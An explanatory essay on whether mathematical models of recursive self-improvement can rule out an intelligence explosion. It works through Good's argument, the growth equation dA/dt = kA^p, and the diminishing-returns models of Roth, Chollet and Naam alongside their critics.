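# Can mathematical models of self-improvement rule out an intelligence explosion?

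## What an intelligence explosion is and what a disproof would have to show

An intelligence explosion is growth in the capability of artificial intelligence that accelerates because AI systems help to build better AI systems. The supposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors, the successors do that research better, and progress speeds up. AI's contribution to this research is called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term broadly enough to include loops whose gains soon fade, so recursive self-improvement may not lead to an explosion.

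Some form of the loop, in which AI helps build better AI, already operates. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They think an explosion could follow. Other authors have built small mathematical models of the loop and concluded that an explosion cannot happen, or is very unlikely. Their critics reply that the models' assumptions already contain that conclusion. To judge the dispute, we need to be clear about what "explosion" means and what a model can prove.

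### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

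Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one. He says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition doesn't establish that. The machine might take a long time to design a successor that is only slightly better, and the successor might take even longer to make a smaller improvement.

Good was less sure that anyone would build the first machine, and called its construction within the twentieth century only "more probable than not". He had been certain for years that an explosion would follow. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and he already used the word "unquestionably" in his essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

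The 1962 essay also suggests where Good's confidence came from. He supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then buy the latent intelligence of the baby Newton. In 1965 he thought it fairly probable that twice the cost of a machine with ordinary human abilities would buy ultraintelligence. Both are assumptions about returns, namely that near the human level a little more money buys a lot more intelligence. He also considered that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be useful mainly for retrieving information and for work that needs little intelligence. Good regarded it as "odds on" that no ceiling exists, which is less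 certain than "unquestionably". An associate editor of the volume dissented in a note, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

Good did not develop an explicit model of growth to infinity, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first discussing the possibility of such growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. Good used a much looser standard, defining "explosive" in a note to the 1962 essay as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

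### Four claims under one name

Later authors have used "intelligence explosion" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI speeds up research by a fixed factor. If research becomes ten times as fast and stays that way, capability follows the same path as before but makes a decade of progress each year. Ord writes this as A(10t) instead of A(t) and considers even this dangerous, because safety research and society's ability to respond may not speed up as much. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes such an initial speed-up from any later acceleration.

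Exponential growth is different from an intelligence explosion. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. Some measures of AI have grown this way for a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with the gains from better algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year.

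Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, as happened with the human population over most of the last two thousand years. In the figures Davidson and colleagues use, the population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, the last ending in 2000. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained rise in the growth rate of AI technology while the number of human researchers and the stock of computer chips stay fixed.

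In the strongest sense, an intelligence explosion is growth with a finite-time singularity, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only for this case and call the weaker kind "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A single large jump in speed followed by steady progress could meet their definition. According to Genewein and colleagues, people now also commonly use "singularity" for any rapid take-off, with or without a mathematical singularity.

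An author who writes that "an intelligence explosion is impossible" could therefore be denying any of several claims, and readers need to know which. A proof that capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date does not rule out growth rates that rise for as long as matters in practice. Research could also run at ten times its present speed even if growth were proven to stay exponential. Conversely, evidence that AI has made programmers faster does not by itself show that the growth rate will keep rising.

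### The growth equation

Many of the models are variants of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability on some numerical scale, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed of progress depends on the current level of capability. An equation like this, called a differential equation, gives the speed of progress at every level of capability, so we can calculate A at later times from a known starting point.

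Suppose A starts at 1 and k = 1. If p = 0, A^p is always 1, so better AI does not speed up research, and capability grows linearly to 11 at t = 10. If p = 1/2, the speed of research is the square root of A, so quadrupling capability doubles the speed. Capability reaches 36 at t = 10, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If p = 1, the speed equals A, so capability grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 at t = 10.

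With p = 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast, so A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. A passes every finite level by t = 1, and the equation therefore gives no value for A at t = 10.

| Growth exponent p | A at t = 0.1 | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
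| 0 | 1.100 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 1.103 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.65 | 2.46 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1.111 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none |

At t = 0.1, the four paths lie within about 1% of each other, so an observer with a rough measure of capability and a short record could not tell them apart.

The dividing line is p = 1 because the percentage growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals kA^(p−1). As capability rises, this rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. A small error in p can therefore turn a prediction of gently slowing percentage growth into a prediction of a singularity. With p = 0.9, capability reaches 1,024 at t = 10, while with p = 1.1 it becomes infinite at the same time.

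This equation has helped to blur the last two of the four claims because it produces super-exponential growth and a finite-time singularity under the same condition, that p exceeds 1. Ord shows that other growth functions can have one without the other, including some whose growth rates rise forever without a singularity.

### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Economists would call p an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In the growth equation, the output is the speed of progress and the input is capability. One per cent more capability makes progress half a per cent faster if p = 1/2, and two per cent faster if p = 2.

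An example from Davidson and colleagues shows why an elasticity of 1 is the threshold. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. Later it has 400 units of input and still reinvests a tenth of its output. If output has also doubled, to 40 units, the system reinvests 4 and growth stays at 1 per cent. If output has risen only to 30, growth falls to 0.75 per cent, and if it has risen to 50, growth rises to 1.25 per cent. The system has a feedback loop in all three cases, but its growth accelerates only if output more than doubles when input doubles.

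The main reason to expect the disappointing case is diminishing returns, where the same effort produces less progress than it did before. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Researchers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both gains were comparatively easy, and neither discovery can be made again. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time. Adding researchers also has diminishing returns, since they may duplicate each other's work.

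Even if ideas get harder to find, p can be 1 or higher, because better AI also supplies more research labour and p reflects the balance between the two effects. Suppose that by the time capability has doubled, the next one per cent of improvement needs one and a half times as much work, but the AI workforce does twice as much work per month. That improvement then takes less time than a one per cent improvement did before the doubling. If it needed three times as much work, it would take longer. A modeller who assumes diminishing returns must also assume how steep they are, because the outcome depends on it.

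The equation also assumes that p never changes. Cunningham and colleagues allow elasticities to vary and note that acceleration at one time does not imply acceleration forever. Davidson and colleagues expect returns to fall eventually in any real system, for instance as it nears a physical limit, which would make any period of accelerating growth part of an S-shaped curve.

### Why models with an infinity are still in use

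Almost nobody expects capability to become literally infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their own model breaks down.

Growth models have failed in this way before. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two millennia of world population data with a curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite, but the population had in fact doubled in less and less time over a long period.

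Ord defends such models by arguing that exponential models have the same defect. An exponential can describe the early growth of a population very well, even though crowding will eventually end that growth. Likewise, a curve with a singularity may fit for only a short time yet cover an enormous range of capability. When p = 2, A reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999. If some limit abruptly stopped growth at that point, the model would have correctly described a thousandfold rise and gone wrong only in the last thousandth of a unit of time before the singularity. Ord also follows physicists in treating a singularity in a model as a useful sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over before that date.

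The absurdity of an infinite quantity is therefore a weak reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion, because it refutes only the strongest of the four claims, read literally. An argument against the others has to show how early growth would slow, since a limit a thousand times above the starting level would do little to reassure anyone worried about what happens before growth reaches it.

### Refuting "must" and proving "cannot"

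Good's "unquestionably" implies that an explosion must follow once machines can design better machines. One coherent model in which the premise holds and the conclusion fails is enough to refute this claim. The growth equation with p = 1/2 is such a model. AI keeps improving AI forever and capability eventually passes any given level, but the percentage growth rate falls the whole time. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly criticize Good by saying that an explosion "may not follow" if ideas become harder to find or something else slows the loop.

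Showing that an explosion cannot happen is much harder. A theorem about a model can rule out an explosion only if the model's assumptions hold, so someone must also show that they are true of actual AI research. Where nobody knows which assumptions are true, the result must hold in every model that the evidence has not excluded. A proof for p = 1/2 is therefore not enough while p = 1.1 remains compatible with what people know. Adding more models without an explosion doesn't help either, because an explosion remains possible until the evidence has excluded every model that has one.

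The same standard applies to people who expect an explosion. Anyone can assume p = 2 without evidence, so the resulting singularity is no more a forecast than the slow growth under p = 1/2. An explosive model counts against the claim that an explosion cannot happen only while the evidence has not excluded that model, and even then it gives no reason to think an explosion is likely.

Many sceptics claim only that an explosion is very unlikely. To support that claim, they need a reason to give the explosive models little weight, not a result that holds in every model. That reason has to come from evidence about AI research rather than from algebra. The evidence needed is how fast ideas are getting harder to find, how much improvements in AI add to the research, and whether those quantities are changing. In a rough estimate of this kind, Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops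 are currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They conclude that their model does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

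## Diminishing returns: how the simplest disproofs reach their result

The simplest arguments against an intelligence explosion rest on diminishing returns. Between 2012 and 2018, three writers with technical backgrounds each used diminishing returns to build a small model in which a self-improving AI fails to explode. In one model the AI's growth is slower than exponential, and in the other two it stops. Working through the models, which can be done by hand, shows that diminishing returns alone do not make the growth stop.

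### Roth's model of accumulated research

In *Takeoff Speed* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Roth examined the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that self-improvement leads to exponential growth. Alexander had imagined an AI that starts by making forty breakthroughs a year and speeds up by about 10 per cent with each one. In his scenario, the first breakthrough comes after nine days, and by the end of March the AI is making one every second.

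Roth reduced the story to two quantities. R is the total amount of AI research up to a given time, and I is the AI's intelligence at that time. Two equations connect them:

dR/dt = I

I = f(R)

Under the first equation, an AI with twice the intelligence does research twice as fast, which is itself a substantial assumption. Roth concentrated on the second equation, in which the function f converts accumulated research into intelligence. If f(x) = x, doubling the research doubles the intelligence. He described this case as research without diminishing returns and compared it to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. If f(x) = √x, intelligence doubles only when research quadruples.

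A whole family of such cases has the form f(x) = x^(1−ε), where ε lies between 0 and 1 and a larger ε means more sharply diminishing returns. Putting this function into the two equations gives

dR/dt = R^(1−ε)

To solve it, divide both sides by R^(1−ε) and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes from time 0 to time t. If R starts at 1, the result is

R^ε = 1 + εt

Raising both sides to the power 1/ε gives R = (1 + εt)^(1/ε). Since I = R^(1−ε), intelligence follows

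I = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

For f(x) = √x, ε is 1/2 and the outer exponent is 1, so I = 1 + t/2 and intelligence grows linearly. As the AI gets smarter, it does research faster, but each unit of research adds less to its intelligence, and with a square root the two effects cancel exactly.

Every other ε between 0 and 1 also makes intelligence grow like a fixed power of time, which an exponential eventually overtakes. As ε shrinks to zero, (1 + εt)^(1/ε) approaches e^t, so within this family only f(x) = x gives exponential growth. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion depends on AI design being a rare exception to diminishing returns, which he found unlikely. He also tried f(x) = log(x), for which returns diminish far more steeply. Intelligence is still below 17 after a million units of time, and reaching 30 takes about 370 billion units.

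The same family fits the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with I in the place of A. Write a for 1 − ε, so that I = R^a. Intelligence then rises at a speed equal to the gain from one more unit of research, aR^(a−1), multiplied by the speed of research, which is I:

dI/dt = aR^(a−1) × I

Since R = I^(1/a), the right-hand side equals aI^(2−1/a), and therefore

p = 2 − 1/a

The table gives the results when R and I both start at 1. The last row is outside the family because a exceeds 1.

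| f(x) | Growth exponent p | Intelligence at time t | At t = 10 | At t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^(1/3) | −1 | (1 + 2t/3)^(1/2) | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| x^(1/2) | 0 | 1 + t/2 | 6 | 51 |
| x^(2/3) | 1/2 | (1 + t/3)^2 | 19 | 1,179 |
| x^0.9 | 0.89 | (1 + t/10)^9 | 512 | about 2.4 billion |
| x | 1 | e^t | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| x^1.1 | 1.09 | (1 − t/10)^(−11) | none | none |

With f(x) = x^0.9, growth is slower than exponential, so by Roth's standard there is no explosion. Intelligence nevertheless rises about 500-fold by t = 10 and more than two-billion-fold by t = 100. Roth presented his post as an exercise in asymptotics, the study of how curves behave in the long run, and he was right about the long run. But the table's figures for this case would do little to reassure someone worried about the first ten units of time.

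The shape of the curve also leaves open how long a unit of time lasts, so exponential growth can be slow and subexponential growth can be very fast. Because R and I both start at 1, one unit is the time the first AI would need, at its initial speed, to repeat all the research that led to it. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the discussion site LessWrong, supposes that this takes 80 years, because the AI matches the whole community of AI researchers and the field is 80 years old. If growth is exponential and the AI gets no more hardware, its software then takes more than half a century to double in quality. Roth likewise pointed out that growth of 1 per cent a year is exponential.

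One commenter on the post asked whether I is the right quantity to plot. In this model, I is the speed at which research accumulates, and R may be a better measure of what the AI can do. If so, growth is quadratic rather than linear in the square-root case, and still faster than linear in the cube-root case. Exponential growth still requires f(x) = x.

Intelligence grows exponentially when f(x) = x, but with f(x) = x^1.1 it passes every finite level by t = 10. Roth acknowledged such singularities in a postscript, crediting Hadi Elzayn, and called exponential growth a knife edge. His scepticism therefore depends on treating f(x) = x as the most anyone could reasonably hope for.

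### Chollet's finite stock of discoveries

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) drew the harsher conclusion that a self-improving AI would stagnate, because important discoveries in any field become exponentially harder to make. He argued that this is why science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

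He supported the claim with a simulation of a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the combination of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that requires at most 100 points of effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's average impact was 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

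Chollet read these scores as an exponential decline, but that would require each researcher to score the same fraction of the previous researcher's total. The second researcher scored 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third scored 79 per cent as much as the second. If the ratio had stayed at 39 per cent, the third researcher would have scored only about 120.

A square root fits the scores much better. Researchers do best by taking the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort. If they halve the minimum impact per point they will accept, about twice as many discoveries qualify, and these take twice as much effort on average. The researchers therefore put in four times the effort for twice the impact, so impact grows with the square root of effort. With Chollet's numbers, the first k researchers have a combined score of about 816√k, so the first three should score about 816,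 338 and 259. The pattern holds for roughly the first 17 researchers, who together collect two-thirds of the field's total impact. About 50 researchers exhaust the stock of discoveries.

In Roth's terms, the simulation has f(x) = √x until good discoveries become scarce. An AI working through the stock of discoveries would improve at a steady rate for a long time before slowing down.

Chollet's model of the AI itself behaves differently because he assumes that each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Call the factor g, which is greater than 1, and let K set the size of the discoveries. The AI's total knowledge then approaches

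K/g + K/g² + K/g³ + … = K/(g − 1)

With g = 1.25, for example, the total approaches 4K, and the AI has 89 per cent of it after ten discoveries. Knowledge also speeds up the AI's work in this model, but the speed levels off as knowledge does. The AI ends up making discoveries at a constant rate, and each one is a fifth smaller than the last, so its rate of progress falls exponentially towards zero.

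The AI's knowledge is capped because the series has a finite sum, however fast the AI works. If the feedback were so strong that each discovery took half as long as the one before, the AI would make infinitely many discoveries in a finite time and still end up with 4K. Chollet therefore assumed the halt in progress when he chose the series. He came close to saying so when he called the result intuitive for anyone who accepts that "there is only so much that one can discover about intelligence".

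Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, though very slowly. Chollet's argument requires gains that shrink by a constant factor at each step. He offers the simulation as support, but its gains shrink more slowly. The simulation does contain a finite stock of discoveries, which must eventually run out. The size of that stock determines whether this happens just above human ability or far beyond it, and Chollet had no data on the size.

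He wrote that it hardly matters whether a field holds a hundred discoveries or a million, since the number changes only the scale of the graph. That is true of the graph's shape, but a million discoveries would keep about 500,000 of his researchers busy instead of 50, and an AI could make a lot of progress before discoveries became scarce. Chollet accepted that progress might be exponential at first if the number of big discoveries were large enough.

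He also remarked, in brackets, that an infinite stock would change the result, because progress would then be proportional to effort. In Roth's model, this is the case f(x) = x. Changing the stock from finite to infinite therefore turns stagnation into exponential growth, even though the AI and its feedback loop stay the same.

Chollet anticipated the objection that science keeps opening up new fields, as the invention of the transistor did. He replied that new fields also come from a finite pool and that researchers find the most important ones first. This extends the original assumption from discoveries to whole fields, where it is no easier to check. He acknowledged that he had chosen the random distributions because he had no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog.

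### Naam's square law

In 2014 the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam published *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, followed soon after by a more mathematical essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI reaches godlike intelligence almost at once. In an interview for Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he said he had no doubt that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but he thought they were much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believed.

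Naam drew his argument from computational chemistry, where even the fastest and crudest methods for simulating molecules take time that rises with the square of the molecule's size. A molecule twice as large takes four times as long. He supposed that designing minds might be similar. In that case, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

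Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that this cannot be right, because the AI could copy itself. The copy would be 100 per cent as intelligent as the original and cost almost nothing to make, so no AI would have any reason to build a successor that was only 70 per cent as intelligent.

Naam's own assumptions do not give 70 per cent either. Suppose the team has intelligence 1 and the AI it built has intelligence 2. Under the square law, the team managed a design of difficulty 4. If the AI does twice as much work in the same time, it can manage difficulty 8, which corresponds to an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. The successor is therefore √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the AI. Naam's figure is 1/√2 when it should be √2. On his figure, the AI would produce a design of level 1.4, worse than the level 2 design its less intelligent makers produced.

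The second essay makes a better argument, using graphs by a reader, Paul Baumbart. The graphs define intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assume that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. Baumbart varied how steeply the difficulty of designing an entity rises with that entity's intelligence. When difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence runs away. In all his other cases, it converges on a fixed value. Naam concluded that almost any steeper rise in difficulty prevents a runaway.

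One rule that fits this description and leads to such a convergence gives every AI the same amount of time to design its successor from scratch. Work is proportional to intelligence, and an AI of level 1 can complete a design of difficulty 4 in that time. Under the square law, each successor's level is then twice the square root of its designer's. The levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4 without passing it. An AI of level 4 would do 16 units of work in the same time, exactly enough to design another AI of level 4.

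Being able to copy matters more here than it did for the 70 per cent figure. An AI of level 4 that starts from a copy of itself already has 16 units of work done. If it adds another 16, the total is 32, enough for level √32, or about 5.7. The next round brings it to about 7.4, and the gain per round approaches 2 levels. R is now the total work, and intelligence is proportional to its square root, so growth is linear, as in Roth's square-root case. The ceiling at 4 arose because each AI had to discard its predecessors' work and start again with a fixed amount of time.

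The same change removes the ceiling even if difficulty rises exponentially with the level of intelligence. Intelligence then grows as the logarithm of total work, so it rises forever, but at the very slow pace that Roth calculated, which could well satisfy a sceptic. However, progress is this slow because the exponential is so steep, and diminishing returns alone do not imply the convergence in Baumbart's graphs. Gwern also objects that the graphs hold the amount of computation in each round fixed, when a capable AI might obtain more.

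A convergence of this kind would limit only the quality of the design. The novelist William Hertling, replying to Naam in 2014, agreed that there would be no hard takeoff but pointed out that software spreads. He estimated that perhaps a few thousand people at most play chess very strongly, while millions of computers can run the best chess programs. An AI that at first needs 10,000 computers might need only one computer twenty years later if chips keep improving at their historical pace, and by then there could be many such AIs. If intelligence means the ability to do AI research, as it does in Baumbart's graphs, those AIs together would have far more of it than the first AI had, even if nobody had improved the design.

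### Gains that add and gains that multiply

The best case in Roth's discussion and the only runaway case in Baumbart's graphs both assume that each unit of research adds a fixed amount of intelligence. In a comment on Roth's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to treating this as the best case. He thought it more natural in theory, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to raise efficiency by 10 per cent than to add one unit. For instance, a training method that cuts computation by a tenth saves a tenth of whatever computation is left after earlier improvements.

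The change has a drastic effect on the model. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and each discovery multiplies it by 1.1. After R discoveries,

I = 1.1^R = e^(cR), with c = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095

One more small piece of research now raises intelligence in proportion to the level it has already reached, by cI per unit. Research still arrives at rate I. Multiplying the two gives

dI/dt = cI²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, and its solution is I = 1/(1 − ct). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/c, so intelligence passes every finite level by about t = 10.5. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic takeoff* describes hyperbolic models as a long-standing source of singularity forecasts.

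For a fair comparison, the first discovery should be equally valuable in both versions. In the table below, each discovery adds 0.1 to intelligence, which is 10 per cent of the starting level, in one version and multiplies the current level by 1.1 in the other.

| Time | Each discovery adds 0.1 | Each discovery multiplies by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 4.21 |
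| 10 | 2.72 | 21.3 |
| 10.4 | 2.83 | 114 |
| 11 | 3.00 | none |

The two versions differ only in whether the 10 per cent gain is measured against the AI's starting intelligence or its current intelligence. In both, the AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, and discoveries take no more work as it advances. The results are almost the same at t = 2. By t = 10.4, the AI in the first version has not yet tripled its intelligence, while the AI in the second has raised it more than a hundredfold.

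In Alexander's story, which Roth set out to test, the gains already multiply. Each breakthrough speeds up the AI by 10 per cent, so if the first takes nine days, the second takes 9/1.1 days and the third 9/1.21. These times add up to 99 days, even with infinitely many breakthroughs. Alexander called the feedback loop exponential, although it is much faster than that, and Roth followed him in treating exponential growth as what had to be explained.

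Roth accepted the criticism, replying that linear feedback was more plausible if breakthroughs produce multiplicative gains, "a simple point that I hadn't thought about". He presumably meant f(x) = x by linear feedback, in which case he was conceding that exponential growth was plausible after all. But the argument implies more than exponential growth, because growth reaches a singularity if the same amount of effort always yields the same percentage gain.

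That is itself a strong assumption, because it means the hundredth improvement of 10 per cent takes no more work than the first. *Why AI may not foom* allows for gains that multiply and for work that gets harder. In its model, researchers rank all possible improvements by how much they gain for their difficulty, then make the best ones first. The improvements fall into groups, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. Since the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, growth is exponential if each group takes exactly twice as much work as the last, faster than exponential if it takes less than twice as much, and slower if it takes more.

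All the power-law cases in Roth's model can be written in this form. If each doubling takes m times as much research as the one before, then p = 2 − log₂ m.

| Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Equivalent f(x) | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | x^(1/3) | −1 | 4 times |
| 4 times | √x | 0 | 2 times |
| 2 times | x | 1 | the same |
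| 1.4 times | x² | 1.5 | 0.7 times |
| the same | 1.1^x | 2 | half |

Counted this way, f(x) = x has considerably diminishing returns. The tenth doubling takes 512 times as much research as the first, and growth is still exponential because the AI has become 512 times as fast. Calling this the case "without diminishing returns" made any assumption of better returns look like wishful thinking. Ordinary diminishing returns, where each doubling takes somewhat more work than the last, are compatible with every row of the table except the bottom one.

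However, gains that multiply do not guarantee an explosion. If successive discoveries, each taking the same effort, raise intelligence by 10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds a factor of about 2.7. This is Chollet's shrinking series applied to percentages, and it also limits total growth.

Christiano said that choosing between these cases required data, and he gave computer chips as an example. Chip performance and research spending have both grown exponentially, but spending has grown more slowly. This implies an exponent a above 1, so each doubling of performance takes less than twice as much research. *Why AI may not foom* considers chips an outlier and points to compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. Research on compilers from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs run only 3.3 to 8.1 times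 as fast, depending on the kind of program. That is slow progress, but compilers can't be placed in any row of the table without figures for the research behind each doubling.

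## Research output per unit of intelligence

Roth's model has two equations, and only the one for how research increases intelligence includes diminishing returns. The other, dR/dt = I, assumes a fixed ratio of research output to intelligence, however intelligent the AI becomes. If that ratio rises with intelligence, an explosion can occur despite the diminishing returns that make growth slow in Roth's model. If it falls, growth is even slower than Roth calculated.

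### Copies, speed and quality

Better AI can raise research output by running as more copies on the same chips, by thinking faster, or by having better ideas and choosing better experiments.

Twice as many copies of an AI do about twice as much work at best, and less if they repeat each other's work. If each doubling of the workforce raises output by only 32 per cent, fifty times as many researchers produce less than five times as much. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that human science scales about this badly. In his judgement, science made no more relative progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly. He admitted that he knew most fields only from a distance, and he put much of the blame on human institutions, which need not hold back copies of a single AI.

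Speed helps more than extra copies when each discovery depends on the one before. Someone who thinks ten times as fast can finish ten dependent steps in the time a colleague takes to finish one, while ten ordinary researchers have to wait for each step before starting the next. Output then rises in proportion to speed, but only while thinking is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by their researchers rather than their equipment. Telescopes and particle accelerators run to full schedules, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time.

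A fixed ratio is therefore the best case for adding copies or speed. There is no particular reason to expect it to hold for improvements in the quality of thinking, since one well-chosen experiment can replace a hundred poor ones. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was less than twice the average size but whose scientific output was far more than twice the average.

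A fixed ratio also implies that intelligence can be pooled, so that ten researchers of intelligence 1 produce as much research as one of intelligence 10. Tadepalli objects to the same feature in economists' standard model of research because it implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Adding more students doesn't help if none of them can have the necessary idea.

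A 1999 chess game comes close to testing this. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, in which about 5,000 people typically voted on each move and four young chess stars coordinated the play. Yudkowsky reports that pooling helped the team play far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

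The World Team also could not copy its best player's skill to its other members, whereas AIs could. A million copies of a mediocre AI may never equal Radford, but once one AI is as good as he is, every copy of it is too. The objection is therefore a reason to expect little from large numbers of weak AI researchers, but a sharp change when AI reaches the level of the best people.

### When research rises faster than intelligence

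The simplest replacement for the fixed ratio lets research output rise as a power of intelligence:

dR/dt = I^b

I = R^a

Doubling intelligence now multiplies research output by 2^b. Roth assumed b = 1. A value below 1 could represent copies that get in each other's way, and a value above 1 could represent better judgement. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dR/dt = R^(ab)

This is the growth equation with R in the place of A and ab in the place of p. Accumulated research grows exponentially if ab = 1, reaches a singularity if ab is above 1, and grows more slowly than an exponential if ab is below 1. Intelligence does the same, because it is a fixed power of R. Its own growth exponent follows from multiplying the gain per unit of research, aR^(a−1), by the speed of research, I^b:

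p = 1 + b − 1/a

When b = 1, this is Roth's case, p = 2 − 1/a. In the table, a stays at 1/2, which is Roth's square root, and R and I both start at 1. Only b varies.

| b | Research output when intelligence doubles | p | Intelligence at time t | At t = 3 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | −0.5 | (1 + 3t/4)^(2/3) | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0 | 1 + t/2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.5 | (1 + t/4)^2 | 3.1 | 12 |
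| 2 | 4 times | 1 | e^(t/2) | 4.5 | 148 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 times | 1.5 | (1 − t/4)^(−2) | 16 | none |

If intelligence grows as the square root of total research, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much research as the one before. An AI with b = 2 does research four times as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. With b = 2.5, intelligence passes every finite level by t = 4.

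Roth's conclusion that only f(x) = x gives exponential growth is thus correct only when b = 1. To rule out exponential growth when f is a square root, a sceptic has to show that b stays below 2, and Roth's post contains no argument about b. Believers in an explosion also have to argue for a value of b, because if b = 1/2, even f(x) = x produces only quadratic growth.

### A singularity from a fixed ratio

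A fixed ratio can also lead to a singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* starts with a human engineer of constant intelligence I who improves an AI of level A:

dA/dt = kIA

Since k and I are constant, the AI improves exponentially. For illustration, the paper equates the AI's level with processor performance and assumes that it doubles every 18 months. It sets the AI's starting level at 1 and human intelligence at 100, so the AI catches up after about ten years. From then on, the AI is its own engineer, and A replaces I:

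dA/dt = kA²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later.

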